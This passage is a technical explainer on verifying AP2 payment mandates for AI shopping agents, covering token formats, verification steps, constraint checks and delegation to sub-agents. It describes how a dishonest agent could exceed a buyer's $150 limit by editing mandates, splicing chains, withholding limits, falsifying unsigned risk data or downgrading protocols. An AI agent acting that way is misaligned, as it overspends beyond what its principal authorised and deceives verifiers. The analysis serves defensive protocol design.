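Version 00 is also inconsistent about the token's type, which could stop two programs from working together. The section on formats gives the type as `kb+sd-jwt`, with a plus sign, but the section on verification requires `kb-sd-jwt`, with a hyphen. AP2's sample tokens use the plus sign, so a program that followed the verification section exactly would reject them.

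### The closed mandates for the shoes

The agent's software now prepares a token for the merchant. Its signed part is short:

```
{
  "delegate_payload": [ { "...": "7VLY-eKT…" } ],  // hash of the closed mandate
  "iat": 1777344157,                      // 30 minutes after her approval
  "aud": "merchant_1",                    // the intended verifier
  "nonce": "b9c8d7e6…",                   // new value from the merchant
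  "sd_hash": "FzLoxbbt…",                 // hash of the open mandate
  "_sd_alg": "sha-256"
}
```

The disclosures that go with it reveal the closed Checkout Mandate:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.1",
  "checkout_hash": "NivWhuqf…",           // hash of the next field
  "checkout_jwt": "eyJhbGci…"             // the merchant's signed checkout
}
```

A similar token for the payment companies contains the closed Payment Mandate:

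```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "NivWhuqf…",          // the same hash again
  "payee": { "id": "merchant_1", "name": "Example Shoes" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 14000, "currency": "USD" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "card_1", "type": "card" }
}
```

In AP2's samples, the audience is just `merchant` or `credential-provider`. Those values would fit any shop or payment company, so a real system should name the particular one, as above. It is unclear how the merchant delivers its nonce, because AP2 leaves the messages between the parties to the shopping protocol, and UCP's checkout response has no dedicated field for a nonce. The unique session number in the checkout partly makes up for this, because the closed mandate contains the hash of that checkout.

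In AP2's example of a purchase made in the buyer's absence, the agent first sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the wallet or other company that supplies the buyer's means of payment. If the mandates pass, the credential provider returns a payment token that is valid only for this transaction. The agent then sends the token and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks those mandates and forwards the payment token to its payment processor, which makes its own checks before charging the card.

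### The verification algorithm

The merchant and the credential provider follow nearly the same procedure, each on the chain it receives. AP2 requires deterministic code to carry it out, even at a shop that uses an AI agent to talk to customers. Call the tokens in the chain *T*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub> and so on up to *T*<sub>n</sub>, and let *σ*<sub>i</sub> be the signature on *T*<sub>i</sub>. The verifier then does the following:

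1. It splits the text at the double tildes into the separate tokens, each with its disclosures.
2. It checks the issuer's signature on *T*<sub>0</sub>, using a public key that it already trusts. The issuer is the buyer's bank or the agent's provider.
3. It hashes every disclosure and looks for the result in the text that the disclosure belongs to. It rejects the chain if a hash is missing or a token has expired.
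4. It checks the signature on each later token with the key that the previous token names in `cnf`. For every *i* from 1 to *n*, Verify(`cnf` of *T*<sub>i−1</sub>, *T*<sub>i</sub>, *σ*<sub>i</sub>) must return "accept".
5. It recomputes the hash of each previous token and compares it with the `sd_hash` or `issuer_jwt_hash` in the next one. It also makes sure that the agent has revealed exactly one mandate from each list.
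6. It checks the proof of possession. The last token must contain the verifier's own nonce, name the verifier as its audience and have a recent time of signing.
7. It compares the closed mandate with any final values that the buyer fixed in the open one.
8. It evaluates every constraint in every open mandate against the closed mandate. A constraint of a type it doesn't know counts as failed.
9. If it is the merchant, it compares `checkout_hash` with the hash of the latest checkout it signed.

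The verifier stops at the first failure. AP2 obliges it to return a signed receipt whether the mandate passes or fails.

The hash comparison in step 5 matters when one key appears in several mandates. If the buyer had also authorised the same agent key to buy a $500 coat, the signatures alone wouldn't show which of her open mandates the agent was using.

Steps 1 to 5 come largely from Oliver, but Oliver's list does not fully cover step 6. It explicitly requires the nonce and audience checks only when a separate key-binding token ends the chain. An AP2 chain ends with the closed mandate, which is supposed to serve the same purpose as that token. For such a chain, the list requires only the checks for an SD-JWT without key binding, plus the hash comparison. This looks like an oversight, because the draft's definition of the format subjects the closed mandate to the usual rules for key-binding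 tokens. A merchant that implemented only the list would have to rely on the checkout's hash to show that the mandate was meant for it.

Step 7 applies if the buyer has already settled part of the transaction. AP2 allows an open Payment Mandate to include any field of a closed one, so if she chose a particular card in the open mandate, the closed mandate must specify the same card. As written, the rule covers every value in the open mandate. That can't be meant literally, because the `vct` field always changes from `mandate.payment.open.1` to `mandate.payment.1`, and a closed mandate has no constraints. Developers have to work out for themselves which fields to leave out of the comparison.

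### Evaluating the constraints

The merchant evaluates the constraints in the open Checkout Mandate. The constraint on merchants requires the shop to be among the entries the agent has revealed, so it fails if the agent reveals none.

The constraint on items is harder to check when the buyer has left the agent a choice. Suppose she had asked for two pairs of shoes, one in red or blue and the other in blue, and the agent ordered one blue pair and one red pair. A simple program might match the blue pair to "red or blue", find no blue pair left for the other requirement, and reject a valid order.

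AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, which asks how much can flow through a network of pipes at once. A pipe leads from the source to each of the buyer's requirements, with a capacity equal to the quantity she wants. Another leads from each item in the basket to the drain, with a capacity equal to the quantity ordered. Pipes of unlimited capacity connect each requirement to the items that would satisfy it. The order passes if

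maximum flow = total quantity required = total quantity ordered

In the order for two pairs, all three numbers are 2, because the red pair can meet the "red or blue" requirement, which leaves the blue pair for the other requirement. In the order for one pair of trail runners, all three are 1. If the agent added socks to that order, the quantity ordered would rise to 2 but the flow would stay at 1, so the order would fail.

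UCP's summary of what a merchant must check lists the mandate's signature, key binding and expiry, and refers to AP2 for the details. It doesn't mention constraints, and none of its error codes is specifically for a violated constraint. A developer who followed only that summary could build a shop that verifies every signature but still accepts an order for shoes the mandate doesn't allow.

The credential provider evaluates the open Payment Mandate. The payee must be on the buyer's list, the currency must match, and the amount must satisfy

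*min* ≤ *amount* ≤ *max*

where a missing *min* means no lower limit. The amount is the whole payment, so tax and delivery count towards the buyer's $150.

The `payment.reference` constraint is harder to evaluate because it contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which the agent doesn't send to the credential provider in AP2's example flow. The merchant later gives the hash to its payment processor, which can compare it with the one in the constraint. But the rules require the credential provider to check all the constraints and return an error if any check fails. Applied strictly, these rules would block the purchase in the example. The credential provider therefore has to obtain the hash some other way or leave this constraint to the processor.

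The specification is also unclear about what exactly to hash. In AP2's sample tokens, the reference equals the `sd_hash` in the closed Checkout Mandate, which covers the whole signed open mandate and the disclosures that the agent reveals. If the buyer had approved three shops and the agent revealed only one, that hash would no longer match the reference she signed. A worse problem arises when her device signs both open mandates at once, because the signed text then depends on the Payment Mandate, which would have to contain a hash of that same text. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a hash. For a joint signature, the reference would have to cover only the content of the Checkout Mandate.

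### One hash for the purchase and the payment

The buyer's two limits would be of little use if the agent could apply them to different orders. The closed mandates prevent this by both containing the hash of the merchant's signed checkout:

`checkout_hash` = `transaction_id` = SHA-256(`checkout_jwt`)

The merchant compares `checkout_hash` with the hash of the latest checkout it signed. If it has raised the price or changed the basket in the meantime, the hashes differ and the agent needs to close a new mandate. Under UCP, the merchant also verifies its own signature on the copy of the checkout inside the mandate, and compares the session number, totals and items in that copy with the current session.

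The payment processor gets the checkout's hash from the merchant and compares it with the `transaction_id` in the Payment Mandate. If they match, the card payment belongs to this order for shoes. The hash is enough for this check, so the card company doesn't have to see what was ordered.

However, the hash also hides the price, so the credential provider sees $140 in the Payment Mandate but can't tell whether the checkout has the same total. AP2 has no explicit step for comparing the two amounts, although it does require the processor to verify that the payment token fits the checkout. The merchant and its processor are the natural parties to compare them. If the agent wrote $140 in the Payment Mandate for a $160 checkout, a properly limited token would leave the merchant $20 short, and the merchant could refuse the order.

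### A $140 order and a $160 order

Now suppose the agent had found the shoes at a higher price of $148, with tax and delivery bringing the total to $160. The agent looks only at the price of the shoes, decides the order is within the limit, and signs closed mandates that correctly state the total.

| Check | Verifier | $140 order | $160 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and hash links in the payment chain | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |
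| Nonce, audience and expiry | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |
| Payee is Example Shoes | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |
| Amount is at most 15,000 cents | Credential provider | Pass (14,000) | Fail (16,000) |
| Signatures and hash links in the checkout chain | Merchant | Pass | Not reached |
| One pair of the named shoes from this shop | Merchant | Pass | Not reached |
| `checkout_hash` matches the latest checkout | Merchant | Pass | Not reached |
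| `transaction_id` matches the merchant's hash | Payment processor | Pass | Not reached |

For the $140 order, the credential provider releases a payment token, the merchant accepts the order, and the processor charges the card. The processor then signs a receipt for the payment, and the merchant signs one for the checkout.

Every signature for the $160 order is genuine. The purchase fails only because the credential provider compares the price with the limit in the buyer's open Payment Mandate. The merchant couldn't have made that comparison from the Checkout Mandates, which contain no price limit. If the credential provider's software skipped the check, the merchant's checks would all still pass, and the buyer would depend on the processor to check the price against her open Payment Mandate.

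The agent receives a signed receipt with an error code, but it isn't entirely clear from AP2's definitions which code applies. `invalid_mandate` means the mandate doesn't authorise the requested action, and it ends the attempt. `unresolved_constraint` means the verifier doesn't recognise a constraint or can't confirm that the order meets it, and it can serve as a signal to ask the buyer. `invalid_mandate` seems to fit a plain breach of the limit better, but a credential provider might still prefer `unresolved_constraint` because the buyer may be willing to pay the extra $10.

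### When the buyer is present

If the buyer had waited at her screen, she would have approved the finished order on the trusted surface, and her device or the agent's provider would have signed both closed mandates.

Verifiers under AP2 always receive closed mandates, so the procedure barely changes with a user credential. The chain has two tokens instead of three, since the device's signature covers the closed mandates directly. The verifier skips steps 7 and 8 because there is no open mandate to compare with, and the agent's key is not used. The hash of the checkout still connects the purchase to the payment. The buyer could also approve the $160 order directly, even if she had earlier told the agent to stay under $150.

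The proof of possession is weaker in one respect, because the agent writes the request to the buyer's wallet, including the nonce, as AP2's example shows. The merchant therefore can't use the signed nonce to judge freshness unless the agent passed on the merchant's own nonce. The merchant can rely on the checkout's hash instead, because the buyer's device signed that hash and the merchant had only just created the checkout.

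According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout, in which the merchant and the trusted surface communicate directly, could often replace this mode. The signed mandate is more useful when an agent carries messages between them, because the merchant gets approval of the exact order in a form the agent can't alter.

A merchant can also require the buyer to approve a purchase that the agent is making in her absence. It might do so if her limits don't identify a specific product and it isn't sure what she wants. The merchant returns `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent asks her to approve the final order, which the buyer in the example would have to do on her phone during the meeting.

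## Which alterations fail, and on what conditions

The agent whose $160 order failed still has a copy of the buyer's mandate and can edit it to raise the limit. No signature can prevent this, but a mandate scheme guarantees that a verifier that runs every check will accept an edited copy only with negligible probability. "Edited" here means that the open mandate contains something the principal's key never signed. The guarantee doesn't cover the closed mandate, which the agent writes itself, constrained only by the buyer's limits.

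### Unforgeability and collision resistance

The guarantee depends on two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that signatures are unforgeable, which cryptographers define through a game. A referee generates a key pair and gives the public key to an attacker. The attacker can request signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the previous signatures. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a message it never asked about. A signature scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power wins with more than a negligible probability, *ε*<sub>sig</sub>.

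An AP2 agent is nearly in the position of an attacker who can choose the messages to be signed, because it drafts the mandates that the buyer signs. After a hundred honest purchases, it has a hundred of her signatures on texts it wrote, but it still can't produce her signature on a text she never approved.

The other assumption is that the hash function is collision resistant. Two different texts *x* and *y* collide if H(*x*) = H(*y*). Collisions must exist, since there are more possible texts than hashes, but an attacker with realistic computing power should have only a negligible probability, *ε*<sub>hash</sub>, of finding one.

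For disclosures, the IETF's RFC 9901 strictly requires only second-preimage resistance, which means that nobody can take a given entry and find a different one with the same hash. It recommends the stronger property, collision resistance, but doesn't require it, because the issuer normally writes the entries and has little reason to cheat. AP2 does need collision resistance, because under Oliver's draft the agent sends the buyer's wallet the whole mandate as a ready-made disclosure, including the salt. A dishonest agent could try different salts until a $150 mandate and a $1,500 mandate had the same hash, get the buyer to approve the first, and show the second to the payment companies.

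Finding a collision is infeasible with full SHA-256, but the official registry of hash algorithms includes shortened versions that the RFC calls unfit for security. One keeps only 32 bits, so an attacker would expect a collision after roughly 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, tries. The wallet and the verifier must both refuse such algorithms, especially because the agent's request lists the algorithms the wallet may use.

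### Why an accepted edit would break the cryptography

Suppose an attacker persuades a correct verifier to accept an edited open mandate. The verifier has then accepted a signed text *T′* and some disclosures, and there are two possibilities:

- The principal's key never signed *T′*. The attacker has therefore produced a valid signature on a new message, which is a forgery.
- The principal's key did sign *T′*, so the edit must be in a disclosure. The verifier accepted an entry *e′* because its hash appears in *T′*, but the trusted surface put that hash there for a different entry *e*. So H(*e*) = H(*e′*), which is a collision.

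An attacker can therefore succeed only by forging a signature or finding a collision:

Pr[verifier accepts an edited mandate] ≤ *ε*<sub>sig</sub> + *ε*<sub>hash</sub>

If the chain starts with a bank credential, the bound needs one *ε*<sub>sig</sub> term for the bank's key and another for the buyer's device key. The agent's key adds no term, because an attacking agent can already sign with it.

The best publicly known attacks on P-256 signatures and SHA-256 take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps on ordinary computers. A machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would need about ten trillion years. But nobody has proved that faster attacks are impossible. In *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) also treat both properties as assumptions. They warn that mandates kept as evidence may outlast the security of P-256, though this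 hardly matters for a purchase that takes an hour.

The collision case also assumes that the trusted surface knew which entry was behind every hash it signed. Suppose the agent's draft lists Example Shoes and one unexplained hash, which looks like a decoy. The buyer sees one shop and approves. The agent later reveals the entry behind the hash, which names a second shop. It didn't need a collision because it had computed the hash from that entry. Oliver forbids drafts that contain disclosures the wallet hasn't received. To enforce this, the wallet has to add all decoys itself and refuse any hash it can't open. Aviv and colleagues list the general threat, in which the trusted surface receives one value and the verifier later acts on a different signed one.

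The definition of unforgeability also permits one alteration to the buyer's signature, which the agent can make without her key. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*), and (*r*, *n* − *s*) is normally valid for the same text, where *n* is a fixed number published with the curve. Substituting the second pair leaves the mandate's terms the same but changes the hash of the complete token. A payment company that used this hash to recognise mandates it had already seen could mistake one mandate for two. It should hash only the signed text.

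### Attempts on the shoe mandate

To raise the limit from $150 to $1,500, the agent adds a zero to `15000`. In AP2's sample tokens, the whole open mandate is in a disclosure, and the signature covers the disclosure's hash. The edited disclosure no longer matches any hash in the signed text, so the verifier must reject the token. If the agent replaces the hash too, the signature check fails. However, a program that verifies the signature but reads the limit from the disclosure without hashing it would accept $1,500. The IETF's RFC warns developers about this mistake.

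Changing the expiry time in `exp` fails for the same reason. But the agent writes the signing time in the closed mandate, so it can sign after the expiry time and record an earlier signing time. The verifier therefore has to compare `exp` with its own clock.

The agent can also get around the deadline without editing anything. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, which defines the payment half of the scheme, lets a closed mandate schedule the payment for a later date and doesn't tie that date to `exp`. The agent could close the mandate within the hour and schedule the charge for next week. To rule this out, the buyer would need a `payment.execution_date` constraint, which her shoe mandate lacks.

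A thief might replace the agent's key in the mandate's `cnf` with his own, but this edit fails like the others. He might instead leave that mandate unchanged, sign the closed mandate with his own key, and put the matching public key in the token format's header field for public keys. A verifier that used the key in the header would accept his signature. The IETF's RFC prevents this by requiring the verifier to use the key named in the credential.

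The agent could write a new mandate instead of editing the old one, but the merchant has no reason to trust a mandate signed with the agent's own key. The agent could also try setting the token's signature algorithm to "none", which the JSON Web Token format allows for unsigned tokens, but the RFC requires verifiers to reject that value. Inserting a $1,500 mandate between the buyer's mandate and the closed one fails too, because the verifier evaluates every open mandate in the chain and the $150 limit still applies.

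A merchant that is careless about which keys it trusts could accept a new mandate. Aviv and colleagues describe how, when keys have no fixed role, a verifier can accept one party's key where it should require another's. Suppose an agent provider has one key for mandates and another for its agents' routine messages, and the merchant trusts both for everything. An agent that can use the routine key can then sign its own mandates. The merchant has to record what each key is for, and the token's type field should help to distinguish mandates from other signed messages. AP2's samples are a poor model for this because their provider-signed tokens use the RFC's placeholder type, `example+sd-jwt`.

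A thief who has the mandate but not the private key can't sign a closed mandate. The thief could try presenting the open mandate alone, as if it were an ordinary credential that needs no proof of possession. The RFC requires a verifier to decide beforehand whether it needs this proof, and not to infer the answer from what it receives. An AP2 verifier always requires a closed mandate, so it rejects an open mandate presented alone. Reusing an intercepted closed mandate is replay, which requires other defences.

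### Joining parts of different chains

Splicing combines genuine tokens that don't belong together. Suppose the buyer's phone uses the same device key for two bank credentials, one for her own card and one for her employer's. She approves buying the shoes with her own card. The agent then moves the mandate to the employer's credential, which it received for an earlier purchase. Both credentials are bound to the same device key, so the mandate's signature is valid in either chain.

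The previous token's hash reveals the splice, because the buyer's device included the hash of her own card's credential when it signed the mandate. Oliver warns that verifiers must check this hash as well as the signature, or a dishonest agent could mix chains that share a key.

Splicing the Checkout Mandate for one purchase with the Payment Mandate for another is harder to detect. Suppose the buyer has also authorised the agent to spend up to $500 on a coat from Example Shoes. The agent finds the shoes for $400, gives the merchant the Checkout Mandate for the shoes, and gives the credential provider the Payment Mandate for the coat. Each chain is complete and correctly signed. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the same $400 order, the Checkout Mandate has no price limit, and $400 is below the coat's limit.

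Only the `payment.reference` constraint stops this purchase. The coat's Payment Mandate contains a hash of the coat's open Checkout Mandate, but the merchant has received the shoes' Checkout Mandate, so the hashes don't match. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires this reference in every open Payment Mandate. If the payment processor doesn't compare the hashes, however, the buyer pays $400 for shoes she had capped at $150. Giving the agent a new key for each purchase wouldn't help, because the agent would control both keys.

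### A field outside the signature

A signature protects only the text it covers. Aviv and colleagues found that AP2's reference implementation leaves the `risk_data` field unprotected. This field holds signals that payment companies use to judge whether a payment looks fraudulent. The agent fills it in, can change it freely, and sends it along with the mandate, and no verifier checks where it came from.

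In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a fraudster with a stolen card runs his own agent. He writes a low risk score and a false claim that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. The credential provider then releases the payment credential, and the processor skips the check that would have asked for a one-time code. The researchers ran their attacks on a testbed they had built, because no complete public AP2 deployment existed. The result therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not how often real systems would allow it.

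The recommendation is to accept risk data only from an authorised source, such as the trusted surface, and only inside the signed Payment Mandate or a separate signed statement. The source matters because the agent signs the closed mandate when the buyer is absent. Moving the risk data into that mandate would stop outsiders from changing it, but the agent could still falsify it. The trusted surface could instead put the data in the open mandate, where the surface's signature or the buyer's would cover it.

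### Withholding a shop and withholding a limit

Selective disclosure complicates the guarantee because it lets the agent change what a verifier sees. If a mandate has *n* entries that may stay hidden, the agent can present up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> versions of it, and the principal's signature is valid for all of them. The agent's own signature stops anyone else from changing the selection, but it does not protect the buyer from the agent.

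Suppose the buyer approved three shops. If the agent withholds two of them, it can buy only from the third. Now suppose the agent could also withhold her $150 limit. The credential provider would then see a permitted shop and no limit. The IETF's RFC requires verifiers to ignore any hash without a matching disclosure, since it might be a decoy. Verifiers also remove that hash from the list before the payment software reads the mandate. A $1,500 payment would then pass, and every signature and hash would still be valid.

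Let *S* be the set of entries the buyer signed, *R* the set the agent reveals, and *A*(*R*) the set of purchases the verifier would accept after seeing *R*. Withholding is safe if the agent can never gain authority by it:

*A*(*R*) ⊆ *A*(*S*) for every *R* ⊆ *S*

A list of permitted shops meets this condition because the verifier accepts a purchase from any shop revealed to it. *A*(*R*) is then the union of what the revealed entries permit, and removing entries can't enlarge a union. By contrast, a purchase must satisfy both the price limit and the merchant limit, so *A*(*R*) is an intersection, and removing a limit can only enlarge it or leave it unchanged. Alternatives may therefore stay hidden, but limits must always be visible.

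The rule also requires a list of forbidden shops to be fully visible, because each entry is a limit. AP2 defines no such list, but anyone may add constraints, and a developer who copied the format of the permitted list would let an agent hide entries. Each line of an order must be visible too. Otherwise, if the buyer wanted shoes and socks together, an agent could hide the socks line and order only the shoes.

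AP2's samples follow the rule. They hide individual shops and products but leave the constraint types and the price limit readable to anyone who sees the mandate. The definitions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* mark the lists of payees and payment methods, but not the amount range, as suitable for selective disclosure. However, they don't expressly forbid hiding a whole constraint. Elsewhere, AP2 says that agents share only the "constraints relevant to the closed Mandates" with a verifier. Taken literally, this lets the agent decide whether a spending limit is relevant, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The wording would be safer if it allowed agents to withhold only alternatives within a constraint.

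The IETF's RFC similarly forbids issuers from letting holders withhold anything critical to judging a credential's validity, such as the expiry time or the key in `cnf`. It leaves each application to complete the list, which for a mandate should include every limit. AP2's open mandates comply in practice even though they put `exp` and `cnf` inside a disclosure, because that disclosure contains the whole mandate and the agent can't reveal the permissions without the expiry time and the key.

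The RFC also requires verifiers to confirm that every field they need is present, in case an issuer gets this wrong. This check works for `exp` and `cnf`, which a verifier knows to expect, but less well for a spending limit, because AP2 makes constraints optional. If the limit is missing, the credential provider can't tell whether the agent withheld it or the buyer never set one.

A credential provider could solve this for prices by refusing any open Payment Mandate without an amount range. A more general solution would be to refuse any mandate with an unopened hash in its constraint list, and to forbid decoys in that list. The verifier would have to look for these hashes in the original signed text, because standard processing removes them.

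### Integrity, binding, attribution and non-repudiation

People often say that a signature "proves authorisation", which combines several properties that come from different signatures.

| Property | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The text hasn't changed since someone signed it | The principal's signature for the open mandate, the agent's for the closed one |
| Holder binding | The presenter controls the key that the principal named | The agent's signature, checked with the key in the open mandate |
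| Attribution | The signing key belongs to a known person or company | The issuer's signature on the buyer's credential, or the merchant's list of trusted providers |
| Non-repudiation | The signer can't credibly deny the signature to a third party | The principal's signature, with evidence of who could use the key |

When an agent provider signs for its customers, the provider's signature takes the place of the principal's in the table, and the merchant can attribute the mandate only to the provider.

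The agent's signature attributes an order only to the agent's key. The open mandate connects that key to the buyer.

Integrity doesn't by itself provide non-repudiation. Suppose the buyer and the merchant shared one secret key and used it to compute a check value for each order. The merchant would detect any change made by an outsider, but it could also have computed the value itself, so the value wouldn't prove to a judge that the buyer placed the order. A digital signature avoids this problem because the merchant can verify it without being able to create it.

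A signature may be hard to use in a later dispute. AP2 requires whoever examines the evidence to verify the Checkout Mandate under the merchant's normal rules, recompute the order's hash and match the receipts to the closed mandates. The normal rules include an expiry check, and a one-hour mandate will have expired long before anyone investigates, so the examiner has to determine whether it was valid at the time of purchase. AP2 doesn't require an independent timestamp, so the evidence for that time consists of entries written by the agent, the merchant and the payment companies.

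Someone also has to keep the evidence. The IETF's RFC advises verifiers not to keep credentials after checking them, to protect privacy, but allows exceptions for legal audits. A merchant following the general advice would delete the proof it needed in a dispute. Aviv and colleagues add that after keys change, old signatures can be impossible to assess if nobody recorded which keys were trustworthy at the time.

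### Conditions for the guarantee

The bound above applies only if the agent cannot use the principal's key. If the agent can make that key sign a $1,500 mandate, it doesn't need to forge one. The bound also doesn't apply if someone steals the key.

Every verifier must also run all the checks assigned to it, because each sees a different part of the purchase. In the coat example, omitting one comparison lets the agent spend $400 on shoes. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that looks for weaknesses in AP2 software. It found all six planted threats in one version of their testbed but only one of two in another, so a clean scan is weak evidence that every check is in place.

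The parties must also agree on which checks apply. In another of the testbed attacks, the attacker answers the agent's search for a merchant with an address that differs from the genuine AP2 address by one character. The agent compares the addresses loosely, accepts the false one and falls back to AP2 version 0.1, which lacks some of the later protections. All the signatures it checks afterwards are valid. The attack fails if the agent requires an exact match and ends the transaction when there isn't one.

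Finally, the merchant or the payment company must demand a mandate for the action. AP2 requires a merchant to receive a Checkout Mandate before completing an agent's order, but a shop that doesn't use AP2 isn't bound by this rule. AP2 also defines an error, `mandates_not_supported`, which an agent may treat as a signal to fall back to an ordinary checkout. If the buyer gave the agent her card number, the agent could type it into the shop's payment form and spend $1,500 without showing anyone the mandate. The credential provider is in the best position to prevent this, because it can withhold the means of payment until it has checked the Payment Mandate, but this works only if the agent has no other way to pay.

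## Passing part of a mandate to another agent

An agent may give part of its task to another agent. Suppose Example Shoes sells the trail runners for $85 but doesn't deliver. The buyer's shopping agent orders the shoes itself and asks a second agent, which specialises in comparing couriers, to arrange delivery for at most $60. This shipping agent needs permission to pay a courier, but not to buy shoes or spend $150.

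*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in a company, where one agent coordinates others. A research agent can read an internal knowledge base but can't deploy software. The narrow permission matters because planted text or a model's own mistake can lead an agent to misuse any authority it holds beyond what its task requires (Niyikiza, 2026, *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*).

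### Copying the mandate or sharing the key

The shipping agent can't use a copy of the buyer's mandate, because it can't sign a closed mandate with the shopping agent's key. The shopping agent could share its private key, but then the shipping agent could spend the full $150 and use every other mandate bound to that key, such as the $500 one for a coat. The $60 limit would exist only in the shipping agent's prompt, and no payment company could tell which agent had signed. Li and colleagues prohibit sharing keys for this reason.

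The shipping agent could also use its own account with the courier, but this creates a different risk if it serves many customers. A dishonest customer might give it someone else's parcel number and have it redirect the parcel. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something its customer had no right to do. Niyikiza recommends that the agent use only the authority it receives for the task.

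The shopping agent can provide that authority by writing a child mandate that contains the shipping agent's public key and the $60 limit, and signing it with its own key. The shipping agent then presents the child mandate with its parent, the buyer's mandate, and proves that it controls the key named in the child.

The shopping agent first needs a reliable way to get the shipping agent's public key. Li and colleagues leave the method to developers. If a thief swapped in his own key, he would receive a genuine $60 mandate.

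### Attenuation

A child mandate must permit only what its parent permits. Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. If *A*(*M*) is the set of actions that a mandate *M* permits, a child *C* of a parent *P* must satisfy

*A*(*C*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

For a purchase, this means that:

- the child permits no action that the parent doesn't permit;
- its maximum amount is no higher;
- its list of recipients contains no one who is missing from the parent's list;
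- it starts no earlier and expires no later.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) turns these conditions into rules that a program can check. For instance, a child may raise its parent's minimum but not lower it. A child that leaves out one of its parent's limits fails the check, because a missing limit would mean no limit. Li and colleagues treat some omissions differently, letting a child without an expiry time inherit its parent's. Either rule is safe, but developers have to know which one applies.

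Niyikiza allows a child to be as broad as its parent, but *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) requires it to be strictly narrower. Under that rule, the shopping agent couldn't hand over its whole task unchanged.

Numbers and lists are easy to compare, but permission names need more care. In Asor's notation, `pay.*` covers `pay.shipping` but not `payroll.read`, and a program that ignored the dot would accept both. Limits written in a general policy language are even harder to compare. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that checking whether one such policy is narrower than another may be computationally intractable. They let a verifier rely on the signature of a server that has already approved the child.

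These five designs and Oliver's Delegate SD-JWT are individual Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than standards. Sweeney counts several dozen such drafts on agent identity or delegation.

### A $60 child and a $200 child

In this example, the parent is a broader mandate in which the buyer also approved delivery by a named courier. The original shoe mandate can't be the parent because it names Example Shoes as the only payee. AP2's item constraint also has to match the whole order, so an order for delivery alone would fail.

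| | Buyer's mandate | $60 child | $200 child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `pay.goods`, `pay.shipping` | `pay.shipping` | `pay.shipping` |
| Maximum payment | $150 | $60 | $200 |
| Payees | Example Shoes, Example Couriers | Example Couriers | Example Couriers |
| Expiry, after her approval | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Verifier's decision | | Accept | Reject |

The shipping agent finds a courier for $45 and presents the chain to the credential provider. Under Asor's rules, the credential provider checks the signature on the buyer's mandate with a key it already trusts. It then checks the child's signature and compares a hash in the child with the hash of the parent. Next, it checks that the child's $60 limit doesn't exceed the parent's $150 limit. Finally, it checks that the shipping agent controls the key named in the child and that the $45 payment is within the child's limits.

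The child mandate with the $200 limit passes the signature and hash checks because the shopping agent signed it. It fails the limit check because $200 exceeds the parent's $150 limit, so the credential provider rejects the whole chain, even though the payment is only $45. Properly written software would have set the child's limit to the smaller of the parent's limit and the requested one, which is $150. The verifier still has to compare the limits, because the shopping agent may be faulty or dishonest.

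Asor's list of checks requires every signature to be valid but specifies the signing key only for the first token. Read literally, it would let a stranger with a copy of the buyer's mandate compute its hash, write a child token and sign it with his own key. Li and colleagues include the missing rule that the key named in the parent must sign the child.

AP2 handles the $200 child differently. Its verifier doesn't compare the two mandates, but checks the payment against every open mandate in the chain. The permitted actions are then

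*A*(*P*) ∩ *A*(*C*)

and the effective limit is the lower of $150 and $200. A $45 payment passes and a $180 payment fails. Oliver's verification steps don't compare parent and child either, and leave the meaning of the limits to the application.

Both methods prevent a payment above $150. AP2's method also works for limits that are hard to compare, because it only tests one payment at a time. Asor's method exposes a faulty or dishonest agent before any money moves, and lets the verifier judge the payment by the last mandate alone. Mixing the two would be dangerous, because a program that skipped the comparison and checked the payment against only the last mandate would accept the $180 payment.

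### Two children of $100

Suppose the shopping agent has a $150 mandate and signs two $100 child mandates, one for the shipping agent and one for an agent that will buy the shoes. Each child mandate is valid because its limit doesn't exceed $150, but together they let the two agents spend $200.

Attenuation can't prevent this because it compares each child only with its parent, not with the other child. It also determines which individual payments are allowed, whereas a total depends on all the payments together. If the two agents use different payment companies, each company sees one valid chain and has no reason to suspect there is a second. Asor acknowledges that the token format doesn't limit the number of children and leaves any limit to the system that issues them.

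A careful shopping agent could divide the $150 into $60 for delivery and $90 for the shoes, but a verifier that receives only one chain can't confirm the split. The shopping agent also keeps its own $150 mandate, since signing a child mandate doesn't cancel the parent. If all three agents spent up to their limits once, the total would be $300, so enforcing an overall limit of $150 requires someone to add up the payments.

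### Who signs and who can check

OAuth, the framework many online services use to give one program limited access to another, already has a standard for exchanging one token for another. A server issues the new token, which can list the agents that acted earlier. This list is only a record, and Asor and Niyikiza both point out that the standard doesn't use it to enforce narrower authority at each step.

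Sweeney describes another weakness, reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised intermediary can submit tokens from two different delegations and obtain a properly signed token for a delegation chain that never existed.

Several of the 2026 drafts let agents delegate without contacting a server. In the designs by Oliver, Li and colleagues, and Niyikiza, whoever holds the current token signs the next one. Each token identifies the key that must sign the next, so a verifier that trusts the first issuer's public key can follow the chain. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) also has the verifier check every link and reject the chain if any link widens the authority.

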